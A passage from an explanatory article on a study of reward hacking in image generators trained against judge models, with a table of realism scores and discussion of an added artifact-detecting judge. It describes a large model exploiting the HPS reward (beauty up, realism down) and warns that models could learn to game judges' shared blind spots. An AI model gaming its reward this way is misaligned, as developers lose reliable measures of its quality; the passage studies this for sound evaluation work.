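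Hong and colleagues treat the impossible objects as reward hacking too, but their results are at least as consistent with a flaw that training failed to remove. They built another judge, ArtifactReward, by asking a vision-language model whether an image contains artifacts and automatically refining that question with only about 200 example images. The ArtifactReward score didn't rise meaningfully during training with the original rewards, which shows that the errors persisted but not that the model had learned to make more of them.

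They then added ArtifactReward to training and had GPT-4o, which played no part in the rewards, rate the realism of the results:

| Reward | Small model | Small model, with ArtifactReward | Large model | Large model, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3550 | – | 0.5470 | – |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.5760 | 0.4745 | 0.6605 |
| GDino | 0.4100 | 0.5550 | 0.5170 | 0.6295 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5600 | 0.5800 | 0.6355 |
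| HPS and GDino | 0.4805 | 0.5765 | 0.5697 | 0.6470 |

The original rewards all made the small model's images more realistic, which is hard to explain as pure exploitation. The large model's results fit exploitation better, since training on HPS lowered the realism of its images from 0.5470 to 0.4745 but raised GPT-4o's rating of their beauty from 0.5528 to 0.6530. The same reward can therefore help a weak generator and harm a stronger one, perhaps because the weak one still has obvious faults that the reward can correct.

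ArtifactReward improved realism in every combination, and for the small model, scores from two other language models trained to rate images mostly matched this result. This supports adding a judge for a known flaw, much as a spectral discriminator targets a known error in the spectrum.

The results are less encouraging about combining different judges. HPS and GDino differ in design and purpose, but training on both still produced distorted objects because neither judge reliably penalized them. Judges with different architectures can share a blind spot, so developers need to test them on examples of the flaws they care about before relying on the combination. ArtifactReward did best on the 202 pairs, at 80%, but it gave the damaged picture the higher score in 39 of them. A model trained against it for long enough might learn to produce images like those damaged pictures.
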